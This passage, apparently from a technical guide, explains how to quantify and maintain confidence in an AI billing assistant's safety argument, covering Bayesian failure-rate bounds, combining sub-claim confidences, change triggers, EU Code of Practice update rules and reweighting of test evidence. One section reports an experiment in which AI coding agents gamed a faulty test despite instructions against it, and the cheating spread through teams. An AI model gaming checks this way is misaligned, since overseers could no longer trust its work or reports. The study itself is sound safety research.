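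Even this is too generous, because Zhao and colleagues proved that the least favourable points depend on how many failures have occurred. With a clean record, the worst place for the 80% was 1 in 10,000. After a failure, it is the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because an almost perfect assistant would hardly ever have failed. If the assessor is certain that the rate is at least 1 in 100,000, recalculating the worst case leaves confidence at 0.44, and returning to 0.984 takes about 4,400 more clean conversations. If the assessor allows that the assistant might never fail, confidence falls to zero and further testing cannot restore it.

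Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the same collapse when they instead asked how likely the software is to handle its next $m$ demands without failing. If an assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, the guaranteed probability is zero after any failure, no matter how many successes there are. They argue that this isn't too strict, because such an assessor has offered nothing that rules out a terrible system. To avoid this result, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, which takes at least three ranges.

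They then compared the Beta prior with $a=b=1$ to a conservative version. The conservative assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below 1 in a million, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The table shows how many total demands each approach requires for a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed.

| Failures seen | Beta prior | Conservative version |
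|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Much of the reassurance in the Beta column therefore comes from the exact shape of the curve. As failures accumulate, the gap narrows only from tenfold to about fivefold.

After a failure, developers often fix the fault and start the count of successful demands again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, a developer who starts again needs 4,602 failure-free demands under the Beta prior, while one who keeps the record needs another 8,229. Keeping the record raises the question of carry-over, which is whether evidence about the old version should count towards the repaired one.

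### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that the outcome of each conversation is independent of the others. Researchers often make the same assumption about language models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, models each response as an independent trial and uses the failure rate from stress tests to predict failures under sustained use.

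Salako and Zhao show how much can depend on whether failures are independent. Their model adds one number, the probability that a failure is followed directly by another. If failures are independent, an assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations overall has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure. If half of its failures are followed directly by another, the chance is 22%, and if nine in ten are, it is 74%. When failures cluster, the same number arrive in fewer, longer runs, so a long stretch without any is weaker evidence that they are rare. Salako and Zhao let assessors state how much they doubt independence, and conclude that ignoring this doubt can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

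This is a reason for the billing company to draw test conversations at random from a whole year of records. A wrong price in a policy document can mislead hundreds of customers in one week and nobody in the weeks before. Three thousand consecutive conversations from a quiet month would be much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

### Combining numbers up an argument

The top claim about the billing assistant rests on four sub-claims, so the company has to combine four confidences to get a number for the whole. Suppose they are 0.984 for the failure rate, 0.99 for the access rules, 0.90 for resistance to attackers and 0.95 for the graders. If all four sub-claims have to be true, and the company doesn't know how they depend on one another, it can add up the doubts. These total 0.176, so confidence in the top claim is at least 0.824. If the four are independent, the company can multiply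 the confidences and get 0.833.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two methods, and Barrett and colleagues followed them. With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative values for their cyberattack argument, adding the doubts gave a confidence of zero and multiplying the confidences gave 0.2. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby advise against both methods for general use, because the resulting confidence falls as an argument grows, almost regardless of its content. They want the calculation to depend on why a claim has several sub-claims. Their example has three sub-claims, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

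| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, independently | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, with each confidence conditional on the earlier sub-claims | 0.76 |
| Each covers separate circumstances of equal weight | Average | 0.85 |
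| Each removes the same doubts as the others | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three inputs give anything from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the row, so the choice of row matters more than the inputs do. Averaging is appropriate when the inputs cover different kinds of conversation, because each conversation is of only one kind. It would be wrong for the billing assistant's four sub-claims, which must all be true at once. Their average is 0.956, but the top claim can't be more probable than the least certain sub-claim, which has a probability of 0.90.

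The last row is the most tempting because a company can raise its confidence by collecting a second item of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing leaves a 5% doubt about a claim and an automated analysis of the code leaves 10%. If the two go wrong independently, the remaining doubt is 0.5%. But if the company is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough for this to hold, overall confidence drops from 99.5% to 89.5%.

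The billing company would have this problem if it ran a second test with the same graders. Suppose each test alone leaves a 10% doubt, and half of that is a 5% chance that the graders can't recognise a serious failure, which would make both tests look clean. The combined doubt is then about 5.3%, rather than the 1% you get by multiplying the two doubts. More tests with the same graders will never bring it below 5%.

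When dependence is more complicated than this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability table for each. In their example, engineers test a program using a procedure that judges whether each result is right, but the procedure may itself contain mistakes. Passing the test raises the probability that the program is correct only from 98.5% to 99.5%. An incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing, but checking beforehand that the specification is clear enough to test against cuts that chance to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked from the air" these numbers, and they value the network mainly for showing which probabilities matter.

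### The dispute over numbers

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, is the most thorough criticism of such calculations. A shorter version appeared in *Safety Science* in 2017. Graydon and Holloway collected twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Most came with a worked example that gave a sensible answer. They reproduced the examples where they could, made small changes to them, and got implausible answers from nine of the techniques.

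One argument covered 21 hazards. Replacing good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence lowered the score for overall safety only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other 20 hazards masked the problem. Describing 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, then lowered the score to 0.08. With another technique, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety from 90% to 86%. A third technique used a questionnaire about the people who had compiled the list of hazards. Two notoriously incompetent engineers could earn a very high score on it, because one question was only about whether information on their competence existed.

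Graydon and Holloway also objected that nobody has trustworthy figures to put into the formulas, and that few of the proposals explain what score would justify a release. The evidence that any technique worked was thin. One team had tested its method on 31 master's students, and another had asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people proposing a technique. They suggested checking whether different analysts get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with lower scores have more accidents.

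Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples depend on calculating confidence in a broken argument. In their method, engineers must establish that the argument is sound before they calculate confidence in it, so they would stop if the evidence about a hazard were worthless. This deals with the most blatant cases but helps less when a sub-claim is just convincing enough for reviewers to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby say, however, that a numerical assessment can draw attention to such sub-claims.

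Bloomfield and Rushby consider the examples about splitting hazards contrived. In one, two sub-claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and dividing the stronger one into ten raises the average to 90.9%. They answer that each of the ten parts would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence. A simpler fix is to let the ten parts share the weight of the original, which keeps the average at 72.5%. Either way, an analyst has to notice the problem and adjust for it.

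Bloomfield and Rushby mention historical examples that could support either side. During planning for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Managers of the Challenger space shuttle relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather.

The missing input figures remain the harder problem. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them reproducible by having language models estimate each probability as a simulated panel of experts. That might satisfy Graydon and Holloway's first test, but Graydon and Holloway had already noted that a method which always reports medium confidence is also perfectly repeatable. Neither Barrett and colleagues nor Bloomfield and Rushby show that higher scores correspond to safer systems. Until someone shows this, a single percentage for a whole safety argument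 shouldn't decide a release.

### When to use a list, a number or both

Some of the objections to scoring a whole argument don't apply to a failure rate. For sub-claim 1, the company can define a demand, draw a random sample and count failures, and another assessor can repeat the calculation with a different prior. A number is therefore worth having for this sub-claim, provided the company also publishes its prior.

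Sub-claim 3 is different because two weeks of unsuccessful attacks are not a random sample. The list of answered and open doubts describes that evidence better than an invented probability would. Rough numbers can still help the company decide where to work next. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation of an earlier version of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, recommends such numbers for finding the weak parts of an argument and for comparing arguments, but not for making the overall decision.

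Even sub-claim 1 needs the list as well. The 0.984 is valid only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the graders recognise a serious failure, and the formula doesn't account for the chance that either assumption is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a simple way to estimate the effect of such a mistake. Suppose the company is 90% sure that both assumptions hold. It expects 1 serious failure in 1,000 conversations if they do and 1 in 100 if they don't. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.9 in 1,000, nearly twice the limit.

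The company should therefore record, next to the 0.984, the answered doubts that figure depends on. These include doubts 1, 12 and 14, which all reopened when small businesses joined. After that, the company could still quote 0.984 for its household customers, but not for all the assistant's users.

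## Deciding which changes reopen the argument

When small businesses joined, the company knew about the change because it had made the decision itself. But many changes happen without an announcement, such as when a supplier replaces a model, a colleague edits a policy document, or customers start asking about something new. To catch these, the company has to work out before release which changes would matter. For each claim, it lists what the claim depends on, states the change that would undermine the claim, sets up a way to notice that change, and names the person who must respond.

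### What each claim depends on

Zhao separates changes to the service, changes in how people use it, and changes in how assessors judge failures, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. The table applies this to the billing assistant, using invented entries. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Decoding settings control how randomly the model chooses words, a cache stores answers for reuse, and routing rules determine which model receives a request. The judge is the person or program that grades conversations.

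| Dependency | Change that would matter | What it undermines | How the company notices | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier replaces the model under the same name | Sub-claims 1 and 3 (reopens doubt 3) | Daily run of 200 fixed questions | Engineering lead |
| System prompt | A new instruction discourages hand-overs to staff | Sub-claim 1: the assistant now answers questions it used to pass on | Daily comparison with the approved prompt | Engineering lead |
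| Decoding | Engineers allow more varied wording | Sub-claim 1 | Daily comparison with the approved settings | Engineering lead |
| Retrieval | Staff upload a new price list | Sub-claim 1 (reopens doubt 5) | Alert on every edit to the documents | Billing policy manager |
| Filters | Engineers loosen a privacy filter that blocks harmless answers | Sub-claim 3 | Daily comparison with the approved settings | Security lead |
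| Caching | The service begins to reuse stored answers | Sub-claim 2 (reopens doubt 8): one customer might see another's details | Sign-off before each software release | Security lead |
| Routing | Short questions go to a cheaper model | Sub-claims 1 and 3, for those conversations | Daily count of conversations per model | Engineering lead |
| Tools | The assistant gains the power to issue refunds | Sub-claim 2, and the stated use in the top claim | Log of permission changes | Safety lead, before launch |
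| Users | Disputes rise after a price increase | Sub-claim 1 (reopens doubt 1) | Weekly count of each kind of conversation | Customer service manager |
| Judge | A language model takes over the first round of grading | Sub-claim 4, and every failure rate the company measures afterwards | Sign-off on changes to grading | Head of quality |

Replacing the model leaves the access rules intact, because the billing database enforces them regardless of the model's output. Less obviously, it can weaken sub-claim 4. Zhao cites research by Zhou and colleagues on the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families. Models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but they also gave more plausible wrong answers, and people missed some of the errors. Graders who caught all of the old model's mistakes might therefore miss some made by a better model.

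Besides the leak listed in the table, caching can cause failures to cluster, because one wrong cached answer can mislead everyone who asks the same question. This clustering weakens the evidence for sub-claim 1.

A new judge can change the measured failure rate, just as a stricter definition of serious failure would. Suppose experts found 4 serious failures in 5,000 conversations, and a language model then finds 12 in the next 5,000. The assistant may have got worse, or the new judge may be stricter. The company can check by having the new judge grade the old 5,000 too, if it kept them.

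Software can check some dependencies. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers write contracts for the connections between parts of systems such as self-driving cars and drones. A contract lists the assumptions about a component's inputs and the conditions its outputs should meet. Engineers keep it under version control and revise it as the model, its training data, the conditions of use and the evidence from operation change. If an assumption fails, the component reports that its output is unknown or degraded. The billing company could write a contract requiring the database to return amounts in pence. If an update switched the amounts to pounds, the assistant would hand over to staff instead of quoting a bill a hundred times too small.

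### Claims with a review date and limits on change

Sub-claim 1 sets a limit of 1 serious failure in 1,000 conversations but doesn't specify which version of the assistant it covers, or for how long. Zhao's form of claim specifies both. In Zhao's hypothetical example, the owner of a billing service accepts a named version, for a described population of customers, only with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of dispute conversations end in a failure of severity 3 or worse. The decision holds for a stated period, as long as any changes stay within stated limits.

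The statistical bound matters because an estimated failure rate can look acceptable when there is too little evidence. In Zhao's illustration, the estimate is 1.8%, but the upper 95% bound is 2.9%, so the owner should not accept the version. The owner can't conclude that the version breaks the limit either. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. If failures kept occurring at the same rate, the owner would need roughly 1,450 conversations in total to bring the bound below the 2.5% limit.

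The billing company could rewrite sub-claim 1 like this:

> Version 1 of the assistant fails seriously in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations under version 1 of the grading rules. This limit applies when household customers ask billing questions in English on the website, in the mix recorded in March. The company has 95% classical confidence in the limit, based on 3,000 conversations without a failure. It will review the claim by 30 September, or earlier if disputes exceed 10% of conversations in any week or anything on the dependency list changes.

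The September date is best treated as a deadline for checking the claim's dependencies, since a test should not be discounted just because it is old. If the company can show in September that none of the dependencies has changed, it can renew the claim on the old evidence. Without a date, it could go on quoting the claim for years because no alert had gone off, even if somebody had switched the alerts off.

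Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the approach as a whole. One open question is whether independent assessors who read the same specification would agree on what counts as one conversation and one failure.

### Finding triggers by challenging the argument

The table above started from the parts of the service, so it omits anything that isn't a part, such as staffing levels. Doubt 15 was that staff might fail to take over when the assistant asks them to. The company answered it with a trial in which staff took every hand-over, but that answer depends on how many people are on shift.

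Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety argument instead. Before release, engineers ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each claim, assumption and piece of evidence. They write each answer as a challenge, which is a statement that isn't true yet but would undermine the argument if it became true. They then decide what evidence would support the challenge, what to monitor to detect it, how to judge the readings, and what reading will trigger a response.

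Their example is the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. These are four of the challenges:

| Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the road falls short of the safety requirement | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, across the fleet | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Conditions on the road differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images unlike those in the tests |
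| Someone has altered the vehicle since release | Updates to sensors and processors | Notice of a modification |
| The detection software has changed | Version number | A version that nobody approved |

Most of these triggers indicate that a piece of evidence may no longer describe the car on the road, without predicting the future failure rate. In tests, the car missed far fewer pedestrians than the requirement allowed, so a 10% rise in misses would still be within the requirement. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set the trigger at 10% to leave time to investigate before the car becomes unsafe.

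That monitor is also harder to build than it looks in the table, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't record the failure. Somebody has to review footage or compare the camera with another sensor. The billing company has the same problem with wrong advice. Customers may believe the advice and not complain, so the company also has to grade a sample of real conversations.

Once a trigger goes off, engineers review at least every branch of the argument that refers to it. More missed pedestrians could mean that the tests were poor, that the roads differ from those expected, or that the alarm is false because somebody set the trigger badly. The problem could affect the whole fleet or only one region. Engineers then either write a rebuttal explaining why the car is still safe enough or restrict its use, for example by lowering its speed or keeping it out of certain places. They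 state the restriction at the top of the safety case until they have fixed the problem, and in an extreme case they ground the fleet.

Rebuttals are the weak point in this procedure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would allow, for example, the rebuttal that the trigger went off in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur, and a busy team could write that every time. A company can guard against this by treating the rebuttal as a new claim with its own trigger, so that the rebuttal fails if the unusual conditions come back.

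It can also be unclear who should respond. Fleet owners, garages, manufacturers and private owners may each hold part of the information about a car, so Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want an identified organisation to be responsible for collecting it. They also want regular reviews of all the monitored quantities, including those that haven't reached a trigger, and of whether engineers should add new ones. They demonstrated the method on a simplified example and left independent case studies for later, so their paper doesn't show that the method catches more problems than experienced engineers would on their own. The method's clearest benefit is that a reviewer can see which claim each monitor checks and which claims have no monitor.

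### The EU's rules for updating a Model Report

The most explicit rules in AI policy on which changes reopen a safety argument are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy) contains the rules for the most advanced models, and the drafters expected these to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The billing company would not be among them, though its supplier might be.

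Before putting such a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and to give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are similar to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's list of challenges, though the Code doesn't require a monitor for each one.

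Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The measure gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
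- The way people use the model, or build it into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, materially improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Together these cover all four kinds of drift: in users, surroundings, the system and outside knowledge. The last four also limit how much a company can gain by keeping its own list of conditions short. But the company still decides what is "material", and a company with a product to sell has a reason to define the word narrowly.

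The deadline depends on how the change came about. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If it discovers a problem, it has "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed limit. The company normally sends the AI Office an updated report within five business days of confirming it, though the Code allows up to 15 more if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. Because the report goes to the AI Office, the billing company can't rely on it to learn of changes by its supplier and needs its own daily check.

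A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model passes the Code's "similarly safe or safer" test. The first exception leaves a gap, because the six-month update doesn't apply if a model stays the same while its users change completely. The change in use is still a ground for an update, but only if the company notices it, which depends on the monitoring that the Code separately requires after release.

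The Code also presumes that a company has met its duty to assign responsibilities if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management isn't also in charge of research or product development. The table for the billing assistant fails this standard, since the engineering lead has to respond to changes they probably approved. It would be better to let the engineering lead investigate but have the safety lead decide whether the claim still holds.

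On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If those fail, it can demand documents, test models itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw a model.

### The objection to fixed dates

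The six-month interval was stricter in an earlier version. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, would have required companies to reassess the risks of every covered model at least every six months while it was in use. It suggested a target of re-running all the evaluations relevant to the highest level of risk and half of those relevant to lower levels. Companies would also have reviewed their overall safety frameworks every six months.

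AI companies objected. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argued that reporting on such reviews every six months was "not risk-based" and would divert safety staff into writing redundant documents. The German parliament's Lobbyregister (2025) lists the paper as a Microsoft submission from February 2025. Microsoft wanted updates to follow major shifts in a model's risk profile. A joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, listed under Google's German subsidiary, asked for evaluations "tied to material changes rather than arbitrary timelines". The subsidiary also submitted a *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which complained that reports every six months keep essential staff away from core business.

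The final Code moved towards these demands. Reviews of safety frameworks became annual unless something prompts an earlier one, the six-month rule gained its exceptions, and companies may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Twelve industry associations had still called the reporting obligations in the third draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

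The companies are right that re-running every test on an unchanged model with unchanged users would mostly repeat old results. But updating the argument only after a material change depends on someone noticing the change, and the companies' proposals don't explain what happens when nobody does. A sensible compromise is to check the dependencies on a schedule, so that missed changes can be found, and repeat only the tests whose conditions have changed. For the billing assistant, that might take an afternoon, compared with weeks for another 3,000 graded conversations.

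### Triggers that are too wide or too narrow

If the billing company reopened its argument after every change, reviewers would face hundreds of reopened claims a year, nearly all of them caused by harmless changes, because staff edit the policy documents most days. Reviewers would start closing alerts without reading them and would miss an important one. The signs of this in the records are reviews getting shorter, one person closing alerts in batches, or almost no reviews leading to a new test or restriction.

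The opposite mistake is to reopen the argument only when the company itself releases a new version. This trigger would miss the price rise and the supplier's unannounced replacement of the model. Because such changes raise no alerts, the company may assume the system is stable until a customer complains or a journalist calls. The clearest sign that the triggers are too narrow is an incident whose cause none of them covered. Another is a safety argument that nobody has revisited for a year, even though the change log lists many changes.

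A trigger can also track the right quantity but go off too late. With the failure rates assumed earlier, sub-claim 1 becomes false once disputes reach about 22% of conversations, so an alert set at 25% would go off only after the sub-claim was already false.

The company can look for changes its triggers missed before those changes hurt anyone. Suppose it logs 400 changes in a year and the triggers reopen the argument for 30 of them. It could pick 50 of the other 370 at random and ask someone outside the team to check each against the argument's claims. If 2 of the 50 undermined a claim, then about 15 of the 370 probably did, and the triggers are too narrow. This check covers only logged changes, so the company also needs to compare the log with the live system from time to time.

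Setting triggers too narrowly is the worse of the two mistakes, because customers are harmed before the company knows about the problem. It is therefore better to set wide triggers and make the first response quick. The Code similarly allows lighter tests at chosen points and requires a deeper assessment if the results warrant one. When staff edit a policy document, for example, the billing policy manager could spend ten minutes checking the new prices and asking the assistant a few questions about them. If the answers are right, the manager records the check and doubt 5 stays answered. If they are wrong, doubt 5 reopens, and the assistant hands over questions about those prices until someone has fixed the problem.

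## Discounting test evidence when users and conditions change

When disputes exceed 10% of conversations, the billing company's alert goes off, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the old tests. The assistant hasn't changed, so each test still shows how it handles one kind of conversation. Only the mix of conversations has changed, and the company can correct for that.

### Reweighting the old results

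To give the correction enough failures to count, this example includes minor ones, such as an answer that leaves out a step. The company has run 10,000 tests, 95% on routine conversations and 5% on hard ones, which matched use at the time. The assistant fails in 0.1% of routine conversations and 2% of hard ones. Hard conversations then rise to 20% of use.

| Mix of routine and hard | Failures from routine | Failures from hard | Failure probability per demand |
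|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.095% | 0.100% | 0.195% |
| 80/20 | 0.080% | 0.400% | 0.480% |

The failure probability more than doubles, although the assistant is the same. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a similar example, in which two careful testers disagree because they use different mixes of images. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure for Germany is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached it by weighting their cat and dog results in that ratio.

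An importance weight is a demand's share of present use divided by its share of the tests. Routine conversations have a weight of 0.80/0.95, or 0.842, and hard ones have a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4. Each failure in a hard test therefore counts four times. This makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 500 of the 10,000 tests. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights over the sum of their squares:

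$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}500\times0.842^2+500\times4^2}\approx 6{,}790$$

By this measure, 10,000 tests on the old mix are worth about 6,790 on the new one.

That figure is too high here. The formula uses only the weights, and it is accurate when results vary about equally in every class. In this example, most failures occur in the hard conversations, which have few tests and a large weight. If the company calculates the variance of its new estimate directly, it finds that the old tests are only as informative as about 2,900 conversations drawn from the new mix. The effective sample size is useful as a quick warning that a shift has weakened the evidence, but it shouldn't be used directly in a confidence calculation.

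### When every test passed

The company's 3,000 original tests contained no serious failure, so reweighting them still gives an estimated failure rate of zero. The company needs an upper bound on the rate instead. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive one for nuclear plant protection systems, which may face a different mix of emergencies in operation than in testing. Of all the combinations of failure rates that remain plausible after failure-free tests, they use the one that gives the highest overall probability of failure under the new mix.

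In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its new share. If all 10,000 tests in the example had passed, the 500 clean hard conversations would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.6% on hard conversations, at 95% classical confidence. Hard conversations are now 20% of use, so the overall rate could be 0.12%. The same bound comes from dividing the number of tests by the largest importance weight:

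$$n_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{10{,}000}{4}=2{,}500$$

Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as discarding surplus tests until the rest match current use. In this example, that leaves 2,000 routine and 500 hard conversations. They also show that an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, equivalent to using the effective sample size, can give a bound well below the true one. Here it would give 0.044% instead of 0.12%.

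The same calculation applies to sub-claim 1, the limit of 1 serious failure in 1,000 conversations. Disputes made up 5% of the 3,000 tests but are now 25% of use, so each dispute test has a weight of 5 and the 3,000 tests count as only 600. The 95% bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. In the conservative Bayesian calculation, which started from 80% confidence that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000, confidence in the limit falls from 0.984 to 0.873. This may still be too high, because the 80% was a belief about the old mix of conversations, and an assessor who expected disputes to be difficult would now start lower.

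The company could return to 0.984 confidence with 600 more dispute conversations, rather than 3,000 new tests, if all 600 passed. It would then have 750 dispute conversations, enough to make 3,000 tests relevant to the new mix. But at the assistant's assumed rate of 40 serious failures per 10,000 disputes, the chance that all 600 pass is only about 9%. The sub-claim is now false, and this fairly small set of tests would probably reveal that.

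A company that expects its mix of uses to change can prepare by running extra tests before release. Bishop and Povyakalo describe 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes, with only six in the rarest. If that class's share grew by 10 percentage points, the upper bound on the probability of failure would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000. An extra 300 tests of the rare class would have kept the bound to about 2.2 in 1,000, whichever class grew by that much. With 300 extra tests of every class, the bound would not have risen.

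Extra tests of rare or difficult conversations don't bias the estimate as long as the company weights each test by how often that kind of conversation occurs. Zhao points out that testers can therefore use the same set of tests to look for faults and to estimate reliability, although these two tasks usually call for different samples.

### Kinds of use that nobody tested

Reweighting doesn't work for a class of conversations with no tests, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Suppose the company starts selling a solar tariff, and questions about it soon make up 2% of conversations. The test results are consistent with the assistant failing in every one of those conversations. The test evidence alone therefore can't show that the overall failure probability is below 2%, which is twenty times the limit, however many other conversations the assistant has passed.

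A Bayesian calculation can give a lower number. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, estimate the failure rate of a class after $t$ clean tests as $1/(2+t)$. An untested class gets a rate of one half, so the solar questions would add 1% to the total instead of 2%. The reduction comes entirely from the prior. If the company believes that solar questions are much like other tariff questions, it can argue for an even lower figure, but it would need evidence of the resemblance.

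The company can test the new kind of use, exclude it, or narrow the claim. Testing may take less work than it seems, because solar questions are only 2% of use, so 60 clean conversations about them are enough to bring their worst-case contribution down to 1 in 1,000. To exclude solar questions, the company would have the assistant pass them to staff, which works only if the assistant recognises them. If it misses one in twenty, untested conversations still make up 0.1% of use, and in the worst case those alone would reach the limit. Narrowing sub-claim 1 to leave out solar questions would keep it true, but customers would still get untested answers, and the top claim would need other support to cover them.

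A new use is hard to recognise when the task stays the same and only the setting changes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

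The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings. A company that had tested agents only on their own could not account for this change by reweighting its results, because none of its tests included a teammate's cheat. If a tenth of its agents moved into teams where they could see such a cheat, and the rates in the experiment applied, the overall rate of cheating would rise from 7% to about 16%.

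Removing bad work afterwards didn't restore the solo result. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The effect also depended on the model: Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. For the billing company, this means that what the assistant can read is part of the demand. If it starts reading notes left by other AI agents, those conversations are a new class with no tests.

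### How finely to divide use

This arithmetic assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same while the shares change. If the new hard conversations are harder than the old ones, and the assistant fails in 4% of them instead of 2%, the true failure probability is 0.88%, not the 0.48% that reweighting gives. This could happen if the company counts small-business disputes in the same class as household disputes.

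Wiesbrock therefore recommends dividing the classes until any two cases in the same class are about equally likely to fail, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically in practice. Each division also leaves fewer tests per class. If the company sorted conversations by four topics, three kinds of customer and three levels of urgency, its 3,000 tests would average 83 for each of the 36 classes, and many classes would have none.

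Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show what one overall figure can hide. CUBICS is a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation, together with a measure of how little evidence supports it. They applied it to software that detects objects in driving images, and looked at the share of people it found:

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty (0 = none, 1 = total) |
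|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The software found only 5 of the 22 people in fog. The sample is small, but if the 22 outcomes were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true detection rate is about 8% to 45%, well below the overall figure. Fog is so rare in the images that the overall figure barely reflects it, but a car moved to a foggy coast would often drive in it.

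CUBICS then combines the situations using their estimated frequencies. The combined estimate is the same 65.3%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as high as when all the images are pooled. This is because it accounts for the poorly tested situations and for doubt about how often each situation occurs. The ratio was between 15 and 25 for other objects. This uncertainty score depends on the amount of evidence and is not a margin of error, so it can't be compared directly with the bounds above.

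The system may also be unsure which situation it is in. If it assigns an 80% chance to clear weather and a 20% chance to fog when a failure occurs, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-weather results under fog, the estimate for fog became noticeably more optimistic because there were so few real fog results. The billing company would have the same problem if its software recorded easy questions about a charge as disputes.

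### How well a test suite represents use

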